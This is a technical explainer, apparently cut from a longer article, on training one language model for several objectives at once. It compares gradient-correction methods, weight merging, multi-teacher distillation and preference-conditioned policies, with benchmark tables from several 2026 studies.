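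Lᵢ = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

The objectives often favour opposite responses in the same pair. In a set of 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, the better summary was longer in 60% of cases, so quality and conciseness conflicted in those pairs. On such a pair, the two losses have exactly opposite gradients, so no update can lower both. The model can improve on both objectives only by learning from differences across the whole batch.

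RACO starts from the weighted sum of the gradients, g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂, and adds a correction:

1. Search near g₀ for the step whose benefit to the worse-off objective is greatest. The solution gives a set of correction weights, p₁ and p₂.
2. Reduce any correction weight that is larger than the developer's own weight for that objective, so that p̃ᵢ = min(pᵢ, wᵢ).
3. Add the corrected mixture G = p̃₁g₁ + p̃₂g₂ to the original gradient, scaled to a fixed fraction c of its length:

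   update direction = g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · G/‖G‖

4. Move the parameters against this direction, since the aim is to lower the losses.

Without the limit in step 2, the correction can favour an objective that the developer considers unimportant. Suppose the developer's weights are 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for conciseness, and the search gives correction weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The limit lowers the conciseness weight from 0.7 to 0.2. The method then rescales the mixture, so quality supplies 60% of the correction's weight instead of 30%. In the experiments, this limit helped most when the developer's weights were far apart.

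Chen and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and a small enough step size, any point where RACO settles is a stationary point of the developer's weighted loss. RACO therefore keeps the developer's priorities, whereas some adaptive weighting rules replace them. It takes a different path to a stationary point, and because a language model's loss has many such points, that path can lead to a better solution.

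The RACO paper compares its method with a plain weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method that works without reward models. For summaries, RACO gave better trade-offs between quality and conciseness on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. When quality had a weight of 0.8 on Llama, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

The results on safety were less consistent. GPT-5.1, judging with an emphasis on harmlessness, preferred RACO's responses to those of the two baselines 51–79% of the time for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, depending on the weights and the baseline. For Gemma3-4B-Instruct, the range was 46–64%, and RACO lost four of the six comparisons. Some of these losses occurred because RACO often gave up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness. All the experiments used two objectives at a time. The researchers chose c separately for different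 models, with values from 0.4 to 0.8.

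## One joint run or several specialists combined

The methods described so far train one policy on all the goals at once. A developer can also train a separate copy of the model, called a specialist, for each domain or reward and combine the copies afterwards. Each specialist learns from its own reward, so the developer doesn't have to put maths and chat scores on one scale. The developer still has to choose weights when combining the specialists, either as multipliers on their parameters or as shares of the training prompts.

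### Weight merging

Weight merging combines the specialists by arithmetic, without further training. The basic version, task arithmetic, has three steps:

1. Train the specialists separately from the same starting checkpoint, which has parameters θ₀. Specialist i ends up with parameters θᵢ.
2. Subtract the starting parameters from each specialist's parameters. The result is its task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀.
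3. Add all the task vectors to the starting parameters, multiplied by a constant λ:

   θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N)

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.0, and maths training raises it to 1.4 while chat training lowers it to 0.8. Adding the two changes and scaling the sum by λ = 0.6 gives a merged value of 1 + 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 1.12. The merged parameter therefore rises by 0.12, which is 30% of the maths change and in the opposite direction to the chat change.

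Merging takes minutes and needs no prompts, rewards or rollouts. However, the specialists must share the same architecture and starting parameters, and choosing λ requires some test problems.

The choice of λ, the fraction of each specialist's changes that the merged model keeps, affects both accuracy and response length. Setting λ = 1/N averages the N specialists, so a merge of five keeps a fifth of each one's changes. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* tested different values on Qwen3-8B, which averaged 42.0 over eight benchmarks before training. Averaging the specialists gave 43.9, while λ = 0.6 gave 53.7. Larger values raised accuracy further but made responses much longer, from 2,042 tokens at λ = 0.3 to 7,334 at λ = 1. As λ grew, up to 66% of responses contained a reasoning trace, even though the researchers had switched off the model's reasoning mode.

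Other versions try to resolve conflicts between the task vectors. TIES-merging keeps only the largest changes, uses their sum to choose a direction for each parameter, and averages the changes in that direction. In the example, it would keep the maths change and drop the chat change. TIES-merging did slightly better than task arithmetic in *To Mix or To Merge* (61.0 against 60.2 on average) but clearly worse on Qwen3-8B (49.0 against 53.7), so developers need to test the alternatives on their own specialists.

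### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Distillation combines what the specialists do instead of their parameters:

1. Choose a student. This is usually the checkpoint from which the specialists started, or a jointly trained model.
2. Draw a prompt and let the student write a response.
3. Give the response to the specialist for that prompt's domain, which acts as the teacher. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's response and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token.
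4. Calculate the reverse KL divergence between the student and the teacher at every position t:

   loss = Σₜ Σᵥ π(v | sₜ) log( π(v | sₜ) / π_T(v | sₜ) )

Here π is the student, π_T the teacher, sₜ the prompt and the response so far, and v a token in the vocabulary.
5. Update the student to lower the loss, then sample new responses.

The divergence is called "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability. The loss is therefore large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the loss at that position is 0.51.

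Many developers use only the token that the student actually wrote, and treat the difference in log-probabilities as its advantage:

Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ | sₜ) − log π(yₜ | sₜ)

In the example, the first token would get an advantage of 0.59 and the second −1.61. Each token has its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same one. Distillation also doesn't need a group of rollouts, because the teacher provides the comparison. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a 550-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, used one response per prompt and found no benefit from more.

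Developers disagree about whether to compare the whole vocabulary or only single tokens. NVIDIA's researchers found that comparing the whole vocabulary didn't help and made the model worse at some agent tasks. DeepSeek compared the whole vocabulary for its V4 models because estimates from single tokens are noisy. The AI company Reflection also did so, and its implementation took about as long as the single-token version, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

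Distillation requires trained specialists to act as teachers, prompts labelled by domain, and enough hardware to run the teachers alongside the student. The rewards are no longer needed. The student's responses should also be ones the teachers could plausibly have produced, because a teacher's probabilities are not very informative for text it would never produce.

NVIDIA ran into this problem because it had fine-tuned many of the teachers on different data than it used for the student. It addressed this with a short warm-up, fine-tuning the student lightly on data from the teachers' training. The table shows scores on office tasks (GDPval), web research (BrowseComp) and expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

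| Test | Student before | Distilled without warm-up | Distilled with warm-up | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The warm-up made a large difference on the two agent benchmarks and almost none on the exam questions.

### Two controlled comparisons

*To Mix or To Merge* compared joint training with training separate specialists in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. All the runs started from the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base fine-tuned on 14 million examples. Each of the five specialists trained for 400 steps, and the joint run lasted 1,000 steps. The specialist column gives each specialist's score in its own domain.

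| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist | Joint run | Distillation | TIES-merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 | 74.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 54.8 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 61.7 |
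| Average of nine | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.0 |

The joint run did about as well as distillation and used 58.3% of the GPU-hours that the five specialists and the distillation run used together. It used about 64% of the GPU-hours that the specialists alone used, which is the right comparison for weight merging.

The researchers also compared the joint run with specialists trained for only 200 steps each and merged, so that both approaches had 1,000 steps in total. The joint run averaged 61.2 and the merged model 57.0. The comparison slightly favours the joint run, because the specialists would have taken roughly a fifth fewer GPU-hours to train.

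Scores changed more on single problems than on average. On AIME 2025, the joint model did better than the maths specialist on 12 of the 30 problems and worse on 9. Three problems account for more than the whole net gain. The joint model was also worse at checking its own reasoning.

*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, from researchers at Fudan University and Tencent, used the same five kinds of task but started from two instruction-following models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B. Each specialist trained for 300 steps, and the joint run trained for 800. Each cell gives the 4B result first. The merging column shows results for task arithmetic with λ = 0.6.

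| Benchmark | Before | Specialist | Joint run | Distillation | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 49.1 / 19.0 | 52.3 / 39.2 | 53.0 / 45.7 | 51.2 / 37.1 | 54.9 / 41.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 59.6 / 45.9 | 63.7 / 50.9 | 64.1 / 51.1 | 63.1 / 51.1 | 63.9 / 51.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 57.2 / 46.0 | 62.2 / 52.5 | 61.1 / 54.5 | 62.3 / 52.2 | 63.4 / 54.4 |
| IFBench | 30.3 / 25.9 | 49.0 / 42.8 | 39.8 / 37.9 | 47.3 / 42.8 | 41.0 / 37.0 |
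| BFCL v3 | 63.9 / 58.6 | 72.2 / 64.9 | 71.3 / 65.6 | 72.4 / 62.2 | 71.8 / 63.5 |
| Average of eight | 57.0 / 42.0 | 63.9 / 53.8 | 62.3 / 54.6 | 63.3 / 53.2 | 63.7 / 53.7 |

The three methods' averages are within 1.4 points of each other on both models, but their scores on individual benchmarks differ by up to 8.6 points. On the 8B model, joint training was far ahead in maths. On IFBench, joint training trailed the specialist by 9.2 points on the 4B model and 4.9 on the 8B model, while distillation stayed close to the specialist on both.

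Merging kept about 60% of the specialist's gain on IFBench. This is roughly the result to expect with λ = 0.6 for a domain that gets no help from the others, since the merged model moves only 60% as far in that specialist's direction. The maths and science specialists help each other, which probably makes up for the smaller step.

The next table gives the computation in GPU-hours. The two studies used different software and settings, so the columns aren't comparable with each other.

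| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 15,779 | 5,220 | 4,670 |
| Distillation, in addition | 1,452 | 741 | 899 |
| Joint run, without specialists | 10,051 | 3,042 | 3,138 |

Distillation takes little computation only if the specialists already exist. For the two instruction-tuned models, the joint run needed 51% and 56% of the computation required to train the specialists and then distill them.

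The Fudan and Tencent researchers also tested whether these methods let a model solve problems that the starting model could not. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k responses is correct. With one response per problem on AIME 2025 and 2026, all the trained 4B models beat the starting model by 4.5 to 6.9 points. With 32 responses, the starting model solved about as many problems as the joint, distilled and merged models. Training had mostly made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. The test covers only 60 maths problems, so the result may not hold for tool use or instruction following.

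### Why other studies find more interference

Other researchers have found that joint training does more damage. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, joint GRPO consistently made instruction following worse. Cai and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on both maths and chat did much worse on chat than a chat specialist.

Some of the disagreement comes from using the same word for learning less than a specialist and for losing an ability the model already had. The joint 4B model in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* scored well below the specialist on IFBench, but still 9.5 points above the starting model. By contrast, the model in the production study became less reliable at following constraints.

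**Training length** explains at least part of the smaller gain. The joint run's IFBench scores closely followed the specialist's when plotted against the number of instruction-following prompts seen. Only 19% of the joint run's prompts were of this kind, so it saw about 19,500 of them in 800 steps, while the specialist saw 38,400. At step 300, when the specialists stopped, the joint run was behind on maths too. It later caught up, and on the 8B model it overtook the maths specialist with only two thirds as many maths prompts.

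Prompt counts can't be the whole explanation. The joint run in *To Mix or To Merge* also trained on about half as many instruction-following prompts as the specialist, yet it scored higher on IFBench. It used twice the learning rate and more steps, so both models may have been close to the best performance they could reach.

The choice of domains also matters. The Fudan and Tencent researchers tested every specialist on every domain. Maths training raised the 4B model's science score by 4.6 points, nearly as much as science training did. Instruction-following training barely affected maths, science or code, but it lowered the 4B model's tool-use score by 9.8 points. The task vectors show a similar pattern, with those for maths and science pointing in slightly similar directions and those for instruction following and tool use almost unrelated to the rest. All these similarities are small,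 so the test scores are the stronger evidence.

**The starting checkpoint** can change these effects. Both studies trained an instruction-following specialist on 16,575 prompts from the same sources. The tool-use score fell by 9.8 points on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and by 0.9 on Qwen3-8B, but rose by 0.5 on the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base. The training settings also differed between the studies, so this isn't a clean test. *To Mix or To Merge* acknowledges that its large fine-tuning stage may have made it easier for domains to help one another, but doesn't test this.

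Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches more directly in *M3OPD-Reasoner*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, which reads images and video as well as text, on science and maths problems with images, on image perception, and on video. Without a fine-tuning stage, the joint run averaged 74.4 and the specialists 75.2. With fine-tuning first, the averages were 73.5 and 74.1. Fine-tuning lowered both averages but hardly changed the gap between them.

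**The kind of reward** is the least tested explanation. The two controlled comparisons used only verifiable rewards, whereas Cai and colleagues used a reward model for chat. A reward model's scores differ within almost every group of answers and often favour long ones, so chat training may change the shared parameters more. None of these studies tested this by replacing a reward model with a verifiable reward on the same prompts.

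The results suggest that joint training works well for maths, science and code with verifiable rewards. It is riskier for instruction following and chat, where a developer should check whether a low score reflects too few prompts or a real loss of ability.

### What distillation can't pass on

The reverse KL is zero when the student matches the teacher, so the loss never rewards the student for outperforming the teacher. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, distilled students made at least 70% of their gains in the first 100 of 300 steps, then levelled off and finished 0.6 points below the specialists' average on both models.

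A student can outscore its teacher on some benchmarks, because it can also learn useful skills from another domain's teacher. The final Nemotron 3 Ultra model scored 54.0 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, while its teacher scored 50.0. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that skills from the office-work teacher helped with data science tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues exceeded the ceiling by adding a joint reinforcement learning run after distillation, using the same prompts as before. Scores are averages over 21 benchmarks, with eight responses per question.

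| Training | Science and maths with images | Image perception | Video | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 78.9 | 53.4 | 69.4 |
| Joint run only | 74.9 | 80.8 | 63.4 | 74.4 |
| Three specialists | 76.7 | 81.2 | 63.4 | 75.2 |
| Distillation from the specialists | 76.6 | 81.4 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| Distillation, then a joint run | 77.1 | 81.9 | 64.1 | 75.9 |

The final model beat the specialists in all three domains. A second set of specialists gave a similar improvement, from 74.2 to 74.8. But the final model also had more training than the joint run in the second row, so the results don't show that this approach is the best use of a fixed training budget.

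Distillation works poorly for skills that the student almost never shows, because the teacher only scores the student's own output and can't reinforce an approach that never appears there. Nemotron 3 Ultra's student closed 88% of the gap to its teacher on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, but only 32% on competitive programming and 17% on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA's researchers point out that the teacher for Humanity's Last Exam gained its advantage from extra training on another model's solutions, which the student hadn't seen.

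*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that larger teachers didn't consistently produce better students, and stressed that the teacher has to suit the student.

Teachers can also interfere with one another, since they all train the same student. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA found that scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few distillation steps and then declined, so it split distillation into two stages. The first lasted 30 steps and gave more weight to domains that improved quickly but tended to decline later. In this stage, the agent teacher received 35% of the prompts, the reasoning teacher 25%, the chat teacher 20% and a teacher for visual tools 15%. The second stage concentrated on chat and vision, which had improved more slowly than the agent and reasoning benchmarks.

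For prompts without a specialist, and for agent and reasoning prompts in the second stage, the teacher was a copy of the student frozen at the start of that stage. The copy has no effect while the student matches it, and pulls the student back if it drifts.

The second stage also limited how strongly a teacher could discourage a token by replacing the teacher with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the ordinary advantage is −6.2. With the mixture, it is −0.22, the lowest possible value.

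### Whether a distilled student combines its skills

A student model trained by several teachers may learn to imitate each one on the kind of prompt that teacher was used for. Nguyen and colleagues found that students do pick up such habits. Their specialists wrote about 11,300 characters of reasoning per science or maths problem and 2,500 per video question. The distilled student wrote 11,100 and 2,500. Before training, the model had written 23,400 and 18,000.

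Learning from separate specialists could cause trouble when one prompt combines their domains, such as a hard maths problem in a casual conversation. Reflection calls this failure "split-braining" and tested for it in Beam, a model that learned from one teacher for reasoning and agent tasks and another for conversation and safety. The researchers placed difficult reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant drop in performance.

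In the test, reasoning carried over to conversations better than conversational habits carried over to reasoning tasks. Models sometimes ignored small changes to a reasoning prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the conversation teacher had taught them. This evidence comes from one developer's own tests, so developers who distil from several teachers should test their own models with similar mixed prompts.

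### When all the rewards score the same response

The specialists above handle prompts from different domains, so each prompt's domain label determines which teacher to use. When every response is scored for both correctness and format, there is no such label to select a teacher. *SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues), which reported the low format scores in tool calling, trains one teacher for each reward and then combines them.

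Those results show why this might help. The small model rarely learned the format when the rewards had equal weights, but learned it well when format had most of the weight. So a teacher trained mainly for a rare reward can learn something that a balanced run misses. Distillation can then pass it on to the student at every token, even when all the student's responses would have earned the same reward.

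In theory, the combined result should be no different from training on a weighted sum. Suppose that teacher k has become the best possible policy for its reward rₖ under a KL penalty of strength β. It then gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) exp( rₖ(x, y) / β )

Suppose also that the developer distils all the teachers on the same responses, with weights wₖ that add up to 1. The weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences is lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to

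π_ref(y | x) exp( (w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)) / β )

This is also the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. Under these assumptions, separate teachers therefore don't offer a better target, but they may make it easier to reach when one reward is earned too rarely for a joint run to learn from it. Real teachers aren't perfectly trained, so the student may end up with a different balance from the one the weights imply.

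### What developers do

NVIDIA's approach changed during 2026. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a joint run on many kinds of tasks with verifiable rewards, which the developers chose because it helped keep the model from getting worse at individual tasks. They trained the model on software engineering in a separate stage afterwards, because those rollouts take much longer and would have held up all the others in a shared run. Training on human preferences came last, to improve instruction following and the general quality of conversations.

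For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA kept the joint run but followed it with two rounds of distillation from more than ten teachers. Some second-round teachers started from the student that the first round produced. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* cites distillation's denser signal as an advantage, since rewards in the joint run were often sparse. Mixing long and short rollouts was still inefficient, so the developers mostly distilled single turns of agent tasks instead of whole sequences of actions. Nemotron 3.5 Super also followed a joint run with distillation.

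DeepSeek dropped the mixed stage for its V4 models to avoid the performance loss that often comes with weight merging or mixed training.

Reflection trained only two specialists for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, so it could develop and test each one independently. It first fine-tuned the student on both specialists' data and on responses they had generated. Fine-tuning alone didn't bring the student up to the specialists' level, but distillation then closed most of the gap. Code, maths and search prompts always went to the agent specialist, and safety and conversation prompts always went to the other. Instruction-following and long-document prompts went to either one with equal probability.

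The student scored higher than its teacher on SWE-Bench Pro (67.1 vs. 62.2) but lower on DeepSWE, another software test (40.2 vs. 43.4). Their scores on AIME 2026 were almost equal (96.9 vs. 97.3).

Interference can also occur within a specialist. Reflection trained its conversation specialist on customer-service tasks in which the model had to ask the user for missing information. The specialist then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers reduced this by adding two penalties to the helpfulness reward, one for unneeded content and one for holding back an answer. Because the two specialists were separate, the developers could fix such problems before combining them.

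Other developers are divided too. Solar Open 2 and Intern-S2-Preview combine specialists, while Muse Glimmer's training ends with reinforcement learning on several objectives. Developers also have to consider how their teams are organized, how long rollouts take and which models they already have, so these choices don't prove that one method is better.

### Choosing a method

A developer can decide in this order:

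1. **Check which specialists already exist.** If they share an architecture and starting checkpoint, try merging them with several values of λ. Test each domain separately, and watch the length of the responses.
2. **Distil if merging loses too much in an important domain.** This is most likely for instruction following. If the teachers had different fine-tuning data from the student, add a short warm-up. Save checkpoints often, because some skills may peak early.
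3. **Without specialists, start with a joint run.** It needs roughly half to two thirds of the computation for training specialists and combining them. This is the natural choice for maths, science and code with verifiable rewards.
4. **Measure how the domains affect one another.** Train briefly on one domain at a time and test the model on all of them. Give more prompts to domains that get no help from the others.
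5. **If a domain falls behind in the joint run, compare it with a specialist at the same number of prompts.** If the two are level, train for longer or raise that domain's share. If the joint run is behind, try a small KL penalty first, and then a method such as Modular Gradient Surgery or OSOL.
6. **Train a specialist only for the domains that still need one.** Distil it into the joint model, with a frozen copy of that model as the teacher for everything else. Slow agent tasks and chat with a reward model are the most likely candidates.
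7. **If the distilled student matches its teachers and there is budget left, add a short joint run.** Distillation has little more to offer at that point, whereas rewards can still improve the model.

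## Training one model whose trade-off can be set after training

So far, each finished model has had one balance of goals, chosen by its developers. A preference-conditioned policy instead takes the desired weight of each goal as an input. The same coding assistant could then explain its code at length to a beginner and give an expert one line. But one set of parameters has to cover all the trade-offs, and the model doesn't always follow the weights it receives.

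A model whose trade-off can be set after training is useful when users want different things, or when a developer can't tell which weighting of the objectives will produce the right behaviour before seeing the results. Training a separate model for each weighting takes much more compute. Lee and colleagues needed 101.9 GPU-hours to train a 7B model at eleven weightings of two objectives, or about 9.3 per run. Their preference-conditioned model took 8.95, about the same as one ordinary run.

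### How the training works

1. For each prompt x, draw a vector of weights w.
2. Give the policy both x and w, and sample a response y.
3. Score the response on every objective. The reward models see only the original prompt, so the requested weights can't influence their scores.
4. Combine the scores into a weighted sum, using w.
5. Update the policy, then draw new weights.

Training therefore maximizes the average weighted sum over prompts, weightings and responses, usually with a KL penalty.

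Suppose the assistant writes a detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for concision, and a short one that scores 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on concision, the totals are 0.76 and 0.56, so training reinforces the detailed answer. With the weights reversed, the totals are 0.34 and 0.74, so training reinforces the short one. To score well in both cases, the model must adapt its answer to the weights. Responses that training compares with each other need the same weights. Otherwise, a GRPO rollout could score higher than the rest of its group just because its weights favoured an easy goal.

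Developers often draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution. Setting its parameter α to 1 makes all weightings equally likely. Lower values favour extreme weightings, where one goal gets nearly all the weight, and higher values favour balanced ones.

### Ways to supply the weights

Early methods used the weights to combine parameters. Rewarded soups, introduced in 2023, trains one specialist per reward from the same checkpoint and averages their parameters in the proportions the user wants:

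θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ

If a parameter is 1.4 in the helpfulness specialist and 0.8 in the concision specialist, averaging them with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gives 1.25. The arithmetic resembles that used to merge domain specialists, with the user's weights in place of λ. Two goals need only two training runs, but training never optimizes the averaged models.

Conditional Language Policy, from 2024, samples reward weightings during training and optimizes the combined model directly. The objectives can share some of the parameters, which saves memory. But with either method, the software has to assemble a different model for each new weighting, which takes a lot of computation if every query has its own weighting.

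Putting the weights in the prompt avoids this problem. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) adds a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" to each prompt. The method, MO-ODPO, samples two responses, labels the one with the higher weighted score as preferred, and applies the DPO loss to the pair.

The MO-ODPO experiments used two small PaLM 2 models and two pairs of goals: helpfulness and harmlessness in chat, and quality and factual consistency in summaries. MO-ODPO gave better trade-offs than rewarded soups, prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning and Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which puts target reward values in the prompt and uses supervised fine-tuning. Training specialists with online DPO and then averaging them gave the highest score on each single goal, but worse intermediate trade-offs than MO-ODPO.

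Part of MO-ODPO's lead came from longer answers. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted 0.002 per token from the rewards, MO-ODPO stayed ahead but the curves moved much closer together. Each result comes from a single run.

How well the method works may depend on the starting model. Lee and colleagues reimplemented it on Llama-2-7B, training only a small set of added parameters, and the model gave nearly the same trade-off at every weighting. DPO uses only which response won. If one response is better on both goals, it wins at every weighting, so the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair. The starting model therefore needs to produce some responses that are better on one goal and some that are better on the other. The original experiments used full fine-tuning, which may also have helped.

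A third approach, used in Multi-Action-Head DPO (MAH-DPO), trains a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. Users then weight the heads when the model generates text. The method later became part of the MAHALO framework, which also uses process reward models to score the steps of a response and guide generation. MAHALO covers mathematics, human values and multi-turn tutoring, a wider range than the chat and summary tasks in most of this research. In experiments, it improved several objectives at once with limited interference between them.

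### Tying the rewards to the requested weights

Even a perfectly trained model can respond unevenly to the weights. With the three versions of the assistant described earlier, every helpfulness weight above 0.6 selects the same version. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, try to make the response more even with a method called Multi-Objective Control (MOC). It puts the weights in the prompt and maximizes

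c₁(w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ) − c₂ max(0, D − φ)

Each J is the PPO objective for one reward. D is the mean squared difference between the average normalized rewards and the requested weights, and φ is a tolerance set to 0.1. MOC chooses c₁ and c₂ for each response using the same shortest-gradient rule as PAMA. It also saves computation by using advantages instead of full gradients.

MOC normalizes each reward as (r − mean)/(2 × std) + 1, so an average response scores 1. Because no weight is above 1, the targets in the second term are never above average, and only the first term pushes rewards up. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give targets 0.4 and 1.6 standard deviations below the running average.

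An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B shows that the terms depend on each other. Control is measured with Kendall's tau, which is higher the more closely the order of the rewards matches the order of the requested weights. A value of 1 means that every pair of weightings is in the right order, and 0 is the value expected by chance. The last column is calculated from tau and the 55 pairs that eleven weightings make.

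| Terms used | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.9 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Weighted rewards only | 6.3 | 0.56 | 12 |
| Match to the weights only | 1.9 | 0.02 | 27 |

The main experiment used Llama-2-7B on a single GPU. Each cell gives hypervolume, then Kendall's tau.

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 / 1.00 | 10.22 / 1.00 |
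| RiC | 6.69 / 0.78 | 9.26 / 0.91 |
| Separate run per weighting | 6.77 / 1.00 | 9.05 / 1.00 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.10 / 1.00 | 8.91 / 0.96 |

MOC had the largest hypervolume for both pairs, but its lead on humour may overstate its advantage. The separate runs covered only five weightings, while the other methods covered eleven, and adding points never lowers hypervolume. A well-trained separate model should also be at least as good at its own weighting as a shared one, so a gap this large suggests that the separate runs fell well short of what was possible.

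Control was weaker with three goals. Tau averaged 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for RiC across eleven weightings of harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. MOC's tau for helpfulness alone was 0.51.

### Choosing which weightings to train on

A model trained on randomly drawn weightings can do well on average while performing poorly on some of them. Suppose 90% of the weightings are easy and 10% are hard. A change to the policy that raises reward by 0.1 on the easy ones and lowers it by 0.1 on the hard ones raises the average by 0.08, so training favours it.

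A fixed distribution can't easily prevent this, because the best distribution depends on the goals. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, a low α on the chat task produced a model that was either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between. On the summary task, a high α produced nearly the same balance whatever the weights.

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed MAESTRO, which changes the distribution during training. It has an adversary that looks for weightings on which the policy scores poorly:

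max over the policy, min over α, of the average of w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ, with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

Here J is the average reward on one objective, and α has a separate value for each objective. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw eight weightings from the current distribution and sample a response for each.
2. Convert each reward to an approximate rank within this batch, between 0 and 1, so that a reward with large values doesn't dominate.
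3. Move the distribution towards weightings with low weighted ranks, using αᵢ ← αᵢ exp(−ηgᵢ). Here gᵢ estimates how much the average weighted rank would rise if αᵢ increased, and η is a step size.
4. Sample responses to 64 prompts, with weights from the new distribution, and update the policy with PPO.

Using a distribution instead of the single worst weighting keeps training from jumping between distant weightings. But a low score doesn't always mean that the policy can improve. If the best possible outcomes are mixtures of (1, 0) and (0, 1), even a perfect policy scores 1 at the extremes and only 0.5 with equal weights, so the adversary would move towards equal weights even though the policy can't improve there.

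The experiments used Llama-2-7B. The first two pairs of goals used BeaverTails, a set of often harmful prompts, and the third used summaries of Reddit posts. Bone Soups is a version of rewarded soups whose specialist models train on uneven mixtures of the rewards. Panacea draws the reward weights from a fixed distribution and feeds them into small added layers. Hypervolumes are averages over five runs, and training time is for the first pair of goals.

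| Method | Hypervolume, harmless and helpful | Hypervolume, humorous and helpful | Hypervolume, summary quality and faithfulness | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | at least 18.8 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO clearly did best on the two chat pairs and tied with Bone Soups on summaries. Its lowest weighted score across the different weightings was also higher. For harmlessness and helpfulness, that score was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups, the next best method. MAESTRO's trade-off curves matched or exceeded those from eleven separate runs.

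The adversary explains only part of this lead. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with fixed distributions, performance fell modestly for harmlessness and helpfulness and much more for humour and helpfulness. Of the three fixed settings, α = 5 for both goals did best on the first pair and worst on the second. A developer with two goals could therefore try a few fixed values first, although three runs would take about three times as long as one MAESTRO run.

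MAESTRO and MOC haven't been compared directly, and their hypervolumes use different reference points. Their baselines also ranked differently, with RiC beating rewarded soups in both of MOC's main comparisons but losing to rewarded soups on both of MAESTRO's BeaverTails pairs.

### Keeping a small set of models

A developer can also train a few fixed models and let users choose among them. Kim and colleagues proposed this in April 2026, with an algorithm called PALM that decides which weightings are worth a training run. A set P of models is an (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio if, for every weighting w, it contains a model π with

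J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε)·opt_w − δ

J_w is the weighted score, including any penalty for moving away from the reference model, and opt_w is the best possible score for those weights. For any weights a user chooses, some model in the set falls short of the best score by at most a fraction ε of that score plus a fixed amount δ.

Versions P, Q and S of the assistant scored (0.8, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.8) for helpfulness and concision. If these were the only possible models, keeping just P and S would reduce the score most at equal weights, where each scores 0.55 and Q scores 0.60. This loss is 8.3%, so P and S form a portfolio with ε = 0.084 and δ = 0. Keeping only Q would reduce the score by 25% for a user who cares about just one goal.

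PALM builds a portfolio in three stages:

1. **Make a grid of weightings.** The grid is finer where a weight is small, because a change from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles that goal's importance.
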